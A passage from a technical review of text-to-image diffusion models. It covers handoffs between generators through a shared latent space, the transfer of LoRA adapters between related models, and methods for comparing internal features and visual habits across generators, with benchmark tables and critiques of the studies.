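Alignment alone has a useless solution in which every encoder outputs zeros, and the reconstruction loss rules this out. For the dynamics loss, each generator takes one denoising step from its own version of the latent. Its encoder converts the result, and the step in the shared space is

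Δz = Eₘ(x after the step) − Eₘ(x before the step)

Without the dynamics loss, different generators' encodings of the same noisy picture were close together, but the next steps from them did not match. This can happen because each step is small compared with the encoding. Suppose two generators' encodings are (10, 4) and (10.1, 4), which have a cosine similarity of almost 1. If their next steps are (−0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.2), the steps are at right angles and lead towards different pictures.

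Adding the dynamics loss brought the steps closer together, but this is weak evidence that the denoisers had learned similar steps. The generators were frozen, so training could only change the coordinates used to compare their steps. The loss did help when Dai's team used Qwen-Image as a teacher for SD3, passing its corrections through the shared space. Training failed without the loss. With it, SD3's score on HPSv2, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, rose from 26.27 to 26.46, compared with 27.92 for Qwen-Image.

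### One compressor or several

According to the method description, all the generators use the same frozen compressor, and every encoder receives the same noisy latent. Dai and colleagues also list the shared compressor among their limitations. If that description is literally true, aligning the latents is trivial. If every encoder and decoder copied its input, the reconstruction, alignment and length losses would all be zero, and a handoff would pass the latent on unchanged.

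Other parts of the paper don't fit this description. An appendix mentions distinct compressor designs, and the public releases of SD3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image have different compressors. The artefacts in the unmapped handoff also suggest that the latents differed, as does the result of T-Stitch, an earlier method that passes latents on unchanged. T-Stitch scored 7.8 on GenEval-v2, a test of whether pictures match their prompts. Every generator in the study scored far higher on its own, although Dai's team doesn't specify which generators T-Stitch joined.

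If each generator used its own compressor, the encoders and decoders only translated between two compressed forms of a picture. In both cases, nobody moved an activation from inside one denoiser into another.

A natural baseline would pass the image through ordinary pixels, with no trained map. The first generator could predict the finished picture from its unfinished latent and expand the prediction into pixels. The second generator's compressor would encode those pixels, and the software would add back the right amount of noise. Dai's team does not report this comparison, so it is unclear how much the shared space adds beyond the baseline.

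### What the combined generators could draw

In the main test, Qwen-Image started each picture and a weaker generator finished it. The software chose the moment to switch by checking when Qwen-Image's prediction of the finished picture had settled. CVTG-2K tests written words inside pictures, and OneIG-Bench averages several abilities:

| Generator | GenEval-v2 | CVTG-2K | OneIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
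| Qwen-Image alone | 41.7 | 0.670 | 0.485 |
| SD3 alone | 22.1 | 0.368 | 0.416 |
| FLUX.1 alone | 22.9 | 0.518 | 0.442 |
| Qwen-Image, then SD3 | 35.1 | 0.649 | 0.478 |
| Qwen-Image, then FLUX.1 | 36.5 | 0.698 | 0.501 |

On GenEval-v2, starting images with Qwen-Image and finishing them with SD3 closed about two thirds of the gap between the two models, so the finished images kept much of what Qwen-Image had contributed. Letting Qwen-Image finish the images itself would still match the prompts better. However, the pair with FLUX.1 beat both of its models on the other two benchmarks.

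An image can also match its prompt better but look worse. The pair with SD3 scored 25.3 on HPSv2, below both SD3 (26.3) and Qwen-Image (27.9), though these figures come from different experiments.

The scores depended on the design of the encoders. When plain convolutional layers replaced the blocks that take the noise level into account, the pair with SD3 scored 27.9 on GenEval-v2, and the pair with FLUX.1 scored 17.4, lower than FLUX.1 alone. A simple map that ignores the noise level was therefore not enough here.

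A test with three generators in a row gives the clearest picture of what a handoff preserves:

| Order | GenEval-v2 | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| SD3, FLUX.1, Qwen-Image | 20.0 | 25.7 |
| SD3, Qwen-Image, FLUX.1 | 24.9 | 23.0 |
| FLUX.1, SD3, Qwen-Image | 25.2 | 25.9 |
| FLUX.1, Qwen-Image, SD3 | 28.0 | 23.5 |
| Qwen-Image, SD3, FLUX.1 | 30.8 | 24.8 |
| Qwen-Image, FLUX.1, SD3 | 33.1 | 25.1 |

Dai and colleagues call these results highly consistent, but the best order scores 65% higher than the worst on GenEval-v2. Images match the prompt best when Qwen-Image goes first, and HPSv2 scores are highest when it goes last. This pattern would make sense if early steps decide what is in the picture and late steps decide how it looks.

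The claimed gains in speed are less convincing. Combining Qwen-Image with the fast generator Z-Image-Turbo cut the time per picture from 18.8 to 4.4 seconds, with a GenEval-v2 score of 33.3. But Z-Image-Turbo alone took 3.5 seconds and scored 39.2.

Each pass through the shared space also loses some detail. The team encoded and decoded finished latents up to ten times, using a space shared by SD3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. The peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 32.4 decibels after one round trip to 23.4 after five and 20.1 after ten. These are typical errors of about 6, 17 and 25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A single handoff loses little detail, but generators couldn't pass a picture back and forth many times.

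### Moving adapters between related generators

People often customise a generator with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small update to its weights that teaches it a style or a particular object. For a weight matrix W, the update is the product of two thin matrices:

W becomes W + BA

If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the update has rank 32, B and A together have 64,000 entries instead of a million. A LoRA fits only the generator it was trained for, so its owner normally has to retrain it for a new generator.

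*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes ProLoRA, which moves a LoRA between generators without training or data. It first pairs layers of the two generators whose weight matrices use similar directions. The similarity score is informative only when limited to the leading directions, because over all directions it is the same for any two matrices of a given shape. For each pair, ProLoRA uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that the source's weight matrix uses and those it leaves unused, and splits the LoRA's update into a part along each set. It then projects the first part onto the directions the target's matrix uses, and the second onto those it leaves unused.

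Suppose a source matrix writes only along (1, 0), and the target's writes only along (0.8, 0.6). Projecting the update (1, 0) onto the target's direction gives (0.64, 0.48), which has 80% of the original length. But if the target were the same model rotated by 90 degrees, its matrix would write along (0, 1), and the projection would be zero. A fitted rotation would transfer the update perfectly in that case. ProLoRA therefore depends on the two generators already having nearly the same coordinates. For a square weight matrix with no unused directions in either model, ProLoRA copies the update unchanged.

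The generators in the experiments do share their coordinates, because they are relatives. SSD-1B, the main target for LoRAs from SDXL, is a smaller model distilled from SDXL, meaning that it learned to imitate it. The targets for Stable Diffusion 1.5 also derive from their source. The table shows how far the style of SSD-1B's pictures was from the style it produced with its own trained origami LoRA, where 0 means no difference:

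| LoRA added to SSD-1B | Style distance |
|---|---|
| From SDXL, ProLoRA | 0.025 |
| From SDXL, ProLoRA without the unused directions | 0.134 |
| From SDXL, copied to the matching layers | 0.166 |
| None | 0.239 |

ProLoRA removed 90% of the distance. It removed only 27% to 68% between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its relatives, depending on the style and the target. Passing the origami LoRA through an intermediate model nearly doubled the remaining distance, but doing the same with the other two styles hardly changed it.

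For LoRAs that teach a particular object, such as someone's dog, plain copying worked fairly well. On a measure of resemblance to the real object, SSD-1B scored 0.352 with no LoRA, 0.475 with a copied one, 0.501 with ProLoRA and 0.539 with its own. Copying could hardly work between unrelated generators, because their weights would correspond to different directions. The transferred LoRA was a good starting point for further training. It reached 0.524 after 250 steps, while a LoRA trained from random numbers needed about 1,000 steps to reach 0.539.

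Farhadzadeh and colleagues also tested X-Adapter, an earlier method that moves LoRAs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL. It requires trained connecting modules and runs both generators at once, so each picture took 16.1 seconds instead of 3.7. Its pictures resembled those from SDXL's own LoRA less closely than ProLoRA's did (0.884 against 0.961), but ProLoRA had the easier task of moving a LoRA from SSD-1B, which is more similar to SDXL than Stable Diffusion 1.5 is.

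### Reusing a shared text encoder

Another kind of adapter works in different generators because they share a component. *Text Slider* (Chiu, Fang and Chen, 2025) trains a LoRA in SDXL's text encoders without running the denoiser during training. To control age, it trains the encoders so that their output for "person" becomes the ordinary output plus the difference between their outputs for "old person" and "young person". This difference is much like a steering vector, except that training stores it in the weights.

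Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the smaller of SDXL's two encoders, so Chiu and colleagues reuse that part of the LoRA there without any map. It couldn't move to Qwen-Image in this way, since Qwen-Image has a different encoder. The table shows how much each adapter increased the match between the picture and a description of the attribute, as measured by CLIP. The last column is for Concept Slider, a LoRA trained in Stable Diffusion 1.5's own denoiser:

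| Attribute | Text Slider, SDXL | Text Slider, reused in SD 1.5 | Concept Slider, SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 3.83 | 5.23 | 2.44 |
| Age | 2.90 | 1.29 | 2.02 |
| Chubby | 1.29 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Curly hair | 1.29 | 0.16 | 2.13 |

The reused adapter did better than the native one for two attributes and worse for the other two. For curly hair, it had almost no effect, perhaps because most of that change was in the larger encoder, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 lacks.

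## Comparing the features and habits of different image generators

ProLoRA moves adapters only between related generators, whose weights already use nearly the same directions. Two unrelated generators might still represent the same features, such as "dog" or "wet street", along different directions. If researchers could pair those features, they would know which direction in one denoiser corresponds to which in the other. Researchers can compare closed tools only by the pictures they produce.

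### Units shared with image encoders

The first pairings involved generative adversarial networks, the older kind of generator. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared single units in three of these networks with single units in five image encoders, including CLIP and two versions of DINO. A unit is one entry of a layer's activation, with a value at every position in the picture.

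The team had a generator make 1,600 pictures and ran them through an encoder. This gave a map of where each unit was active in each picture. The team resampled the maps to the same size and computed the correlation between every generator unit and every encoder unit, over all pictures and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. About 50 concepts typically emerged, including heads, hands, shirts, outlines and shading.

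They also used the pairs to carry information into a generator. They ran a photograph of a dog through an encoder and recorded the activity of the paired units. They then searched for a random input that produced the same pattern in a generator trained on cats, and the generator drew a cat in the dog's pose. This method changes the generator's input rather than adding a vector to its activations. It improved precision only slightly. When they used it to help reproduce 5,000 photographs, the typical error fell from about 51 to 43 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

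*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to current denoisers, including Sana and Flux.2 Klein, and counted two units as a match only if each was the other's closest. The number of matches grew with model size, but more slowly than the number of units, with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many units would give about four times as many matches. When the team shuffled the positions in one model, so that each activation was compared with one from a different position, only 20 to 100 matches remained.

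Both studies compared generators with encoders, but neither compared one generator with another. A shared encoder could allow an indirect comparison, since units from two generators that match the same CLIP unit probably match each other. But the 2026 study compared each generator with a different set of encoders, so its results can't be combined this way.

### Sparse features inside denoisers

A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, so other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on denoisers. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained them on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1 with 12 billion parameters. They used four layers and focused on one about halfway through the model. At first, more than 99% of the features never became active, because a few dozen directions account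 for most of the variation in the model's activations. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction cut the share of inactive features to below 30%.

A vision-language model was used to measure whether the features were understandable. It wrote a description based on pictures with the active areas painted blue, then judged whether other pictures fitted that description. Sparse features generally scored better than single units, although a few units scored extremely well.

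Turning a feature up often added what its description suggested, but only when the prompt was already related to it. For example, turning up a feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at all seven steps caused visible flaws, so the team steered only at the first five. The team gives examples of these effects but does not report a success rate.

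In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured steering on a larger scale. They trained 150 autoencoders, each with 18,432 features, on five layers of two small generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which can both generate an image in one step. For each feature, their software collects the 64 image patches that activate it most and averages their embeddings from SigLIP 2, which encodes both images and text. To find a feature for "red dress", it subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and picks the feature whose average is closest to the result. During generation, the software adds that feature's direction to the activations only where the dress is.

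The test had 1,000 cases, covering 100 changes of colour, material, pattern and the like. The score is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the steered region and the target text, here in thousandths:

| Generator | One sparse feature | Native vector | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 30.6 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 19.9 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| SANA, with features from SANA-Sprint | 28.4 | 34.8 | 39.3 |

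The first column shows averages over 15 autoencoders from the middle layer. The native vector is the difference between the generator's own activations for the original and the changed prompt.

These scores are probably too favourable. For each case, Xu and colleagues kept the steering strength with the highest score, and they used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to judge the picture. The results table has no random feature as a control, and picking the best of several strengths could give even a random feature a positive score. The choice of feature did matter, though, since searching for "red dress" without subtracting "dress" gave lower average scores in all 45 comparisons.

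The last row of the table comes closest to a transfer between denoisers. SANA-Sprint is a distilled version of SANA, and Xu and colleagues used its features in SANA without a map. The features achieved 82% of the native vector's effect in SANA, compared with 79% in SANA-Sprint. They disturbed the rest of the picture about 49% more in SANA than in SANA-Sprint, but so did the native vector, so the reuse doesn't seem to be the cause. Like copying adapters between related models, this reuse depends on shared coordinates, so it provides little evidence about generators that were trained separately.

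Neither study pairs the features of one generator with those of another. Xu and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt and compared only their overall scores. Shabalin and colleagues suggest comparing FLUX.1 Schnell with the related FLUX.1 Dev in future work. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a feature-by-feature comparison of two text-to-image denoisers. The shared space that linked Qwen-Image to other generators aligned only their latents.

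### What a comparison would require

Recording both generators' activations while they draw from the same prompt and the same noise can miss features they share. If one generator puts the dog on the left and the other puts it on the right, their "dog" features will be active at different positions, so the correlation between them will be negative even though both features detect dogs.

Starting from finished pictures avoids this problem. A researcher could compress each picture with each generator's own compressor, add noise, and run one denoising step in both generators. Both would then process the same dog in the same place. If the generators use different grids of positions, the researcher can resample the activation maps, as in *Rosetta Neurons*. The autoencoders for SANA-Sprint and FLUX.1 Schnell are poorly suited to this because their developers mostly recorded activations at a single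 step from pure noise, before the input contained any picture.

Matching the steps is harder because the same proportion of noise may hide more detail in one compressor's latent than in the other's. It may be better to match steps at which both denoisers predict the finished picture equally well. The researcher should also repeat the comparison with an empty prompt to check that the matching features don't merely reflect the caption.

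### Pairing the features

Suppose two generators process the same noisy picture of a dog in snow, divided into six cells. Each has three features, with these strengths:

| Cell | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Dog's body | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Snow, left | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow, right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
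| Sky, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The correlations over the six cells are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.46 | 0.97 | −0.50 |
| A2 | 0.93 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| A3 | −0.29 | 0.80 | −0.32 |

A1 and B2 are each other's closest match, and so are A2 and B1. A3, which is active only on the head, is closest to B2, but B2 is closer to A1 than to A3, so A3 has no partner. B3 has none either, because generator A has no feature for sky. Differences in scale don't affect correlation, so they don't change the matches.

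A1 and B2 don't match exactly, because B2 is stronger on the head. B2's strength equals 2×A1 + ⅔×A3 in every cell, so generator A's features are enough to predict B2, although none of them is the same as B2.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of agreement in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. Translation means one model's features are enough to rebuild the other's activation. Concept consistency is stricter and requires the features themselves to match one to one. The two are equivalent if the autoencoders rebuild activations perfectly and no two lists of feature strengths give the same activation. Real autoencoders don't meet these conditions, and in the team's tests, training for one kind of agreement didn't reliably produce the other. Translation may be enough for steering with a translated vector, but claiming that two generators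 have the same "dog" feature requires concept consistency.

Dhimoila's team trained pairs of autoencoders with penalties for both kinds of failure. On real embeddings, matching only the overall distribution of features did not pair individual inputs correctly, but making 1% of the training data matched pairs was enough to fix this. Matched pairs are easy to make for image generators, since any picture can be run through both models.

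They also checked the pairings with people. Participants saw the pictures that most activated a feature in one model, then chose between two sets of pictures from the other model. The odds of choosing the right set were 1.5 times as high for features with a high alignment score as for equally clear features with a low score. A feature can therefore be easy to understand in one model without having a good match in the other.

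Two further problems could make generators look more different than they are. First, Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features when they start from different random numbers. The baseline should therefore be the overlap between two autoencoders for the same generator. Second, many features may be unused. One autoencoder for Nitro-1-PixArt rebuilt 99.97% of the variance in the activations with only 1.5% of its features active over a long stretch of text-prompted pictures.

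Features can also be paired wrongly because visual attributes occur together. *CASL* (He, Xiong et al., 2026) notes that a smile also changes the cheeks and eyes, so a feature that is active on smiling faces may not represent smiling. A feature for smiles in one generator could then correlate well with a feature for raised cheeks in another. A researcher could check a pair by turning up each feature in its own generator and seeing whether both pictures change in the same way.

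### Comparing the pictures alone

Using a single outside model to describe every picture avoids the pairing problem. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2. They had four generators, including PixArt and Stable Diffusion 1.5, draw pictures from the captions of real photographs. For each feature k, they compared its average strength in the generated pictures, gₖ, with its average in the real ones, rₖ:

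δₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(rₖ − gₖ))

A value of 0.5 means no difference. Values above 0.9, where gₖ exceeds rₖ by at least 2.2, mark features that a generator exaggerates, and values below 0.1 mark features it suppresses. For example, the generated pictures had too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds, and too few bird feeders and DVDs.

The features all belong to DINOv2, so the "palm tree" feature is the same for every generator. But an average over all captions can miss a habit that depends on the caption. If a generator adds flames only when the caption describes someone angry, flames will still be rare overall.

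CompCon, which Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) present in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, looks for such habits. It needs only pictures, so it also works on closed tools:

1. Two generators each draw three pictures for every prompt. For a sample of 50 prompts, GPT-4o compares the two sets and lists what appears more often in the first generator's pictures.
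2. CLIP checks each attribute on the whole set of prompts. A prompt counts as diverging if the first generator's pictures match the attribute well enough, and better than the second's by a set margin.
3. GPT-4o receives up to 25 diverging prompts and 25 others, and describes what sets the diverging ones apart.
4. GPT-4o writes 25 new prompts that fit the description but don't mention the attribute. Both generators draw them, and CLIP checks the results.
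5. The program adds the new prompts to its collection and repeats steps 3 and 4. It keeps the description that produced the highest share of diverging prompts.

For the main comparison, between PixArt and SDXL-Lightning (a fast version of SDXL), the starting prompts combined a style, an adjective and a subject, as in "a sketch of an angry robot". PixArt tended to add flames to prompts about strong emotions such as anger, even when the prompt had nothing to do with fire. Repeating the search made the descriptions much more accurate:

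| Attribute | Generator that adds it | Diverging prompts, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet streets, for sad or lonely city scenes | PixArt | 8% | 52% |
| Circular mandala patterns, for cosmic themes | SDXL-Lightning | 12% | 76% |
| Decay, for abandoned places | PixArt | 8% | 44% |

With 25 prompts per round, 52% is 13 prompts. The final figures are probably somewhat too high because the program keeps its best round. A fresh set of prompts would give a fairer estimate.

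### How often CompCon is right

Nobody has a complete list of the real differences between two generators, so Dunlap and colleagues tested CompCon on 60 differences that they created. They used one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, for both sides. For prompts about peaceful scenes, for example, they secretly added "neon colours" to the prompts on one side. Each test also included 200 prompts with no planted difference. GPT-4o scored each answer as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0):

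| Method | Attribute, first answer | Attribute, best of five | Prompt description, first answer | Prompt description, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCon | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| VisDiff, an earlier method | 0.47 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Word counts in captions or prompts | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o with captions | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Partly right answers count as half, so an average of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were exactly right. GPT-4o helped to invent the differences, searched for them and graded the answers, which might favour CompCon. But its grades agreed with people's almost as well as people's grades agreed with each other (0.635 against 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement).

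CompCon tolerates some mistakes by the model that proposes attributes. When that model had to guess without seeing the pictures in 25% of cases, the score for CompCon's first answer fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, because CLIP filters out most bad guesses. Made-up attributes appeared to diverge on at most 1% of prompts, compared with 15% for real ones. The 1% figure suggests that CLIP's check works, but it isn't a false-positive rate for comparing two real generators, whose pictures differ in many ways at once. CLIP could, for example, mistake a red sky for flames.

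### Same features, different habits

PixArt's flames are compatible with largely shared representations. Both generators may have features for anger and fire, and differ only in how strongly the anger feature activates the fire feature. Bangachev and colleagues' account, in which models share attributes but with different strengths, would predict such differences.

Such a habit would barely change a similarity score. For example, in a neighbour score over 1,000 concepts with k = 10, "anger" and "fire" might be neighbours in one generator but not in the other. Each would then lose one of its ten shared neighbours, lowering the average score by 2 × 0.1 / 1,000, or 0.0002. The scores therefore can't rule out differences that matter to users, such as PixArt's tendency to draw old men for traditional trades.

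Generators' habits may depend more on their training pictures than on their design. When Dunlap and colleagues compared four generators in pairs, PixArt and Playground 2.5 both produced the flames, while SDXL-Lightning and Dreamlike both drew women with glasses and short hair for office jobs. Playground is based on SDXL and PixArt isn't, so a shared base model doesn't explain the flames. Dunlap's team suspects they appear because the developers of PixArt and Playground both selected especially attractive pictures for training, but this remains a guess because the comparison covered only four generators.

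Pictures alone don't show which part of a generator causes a habit. If a generator draws flames when the prompt says "angry", a program that rewrites prompts might have added the word "fiery". The text encoder might also place "angry" close to "burning", or the denoiser might add flames to an encoding that contains nothing about fire. All three would produce the same pictures, so researchers can't use CompCon to find out which component to steer.

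With an open generator, a researcher could test this directly by finding a "flames" feature in the denoiser, using a tool like D-Scope, and turning it down while the generator draws an angry opera singer. This would be more informative than swapping "angry" for "calm" in the encoded prompt, which would remove the flames in both of the last two cases. If turning the feature down removes the flames and the singer still looks angry, the denoiser represents anger and flames separately. Measuring how strongly the text encoder's output already points towards "fire" would then show how much of the link between them comes from the encoder.
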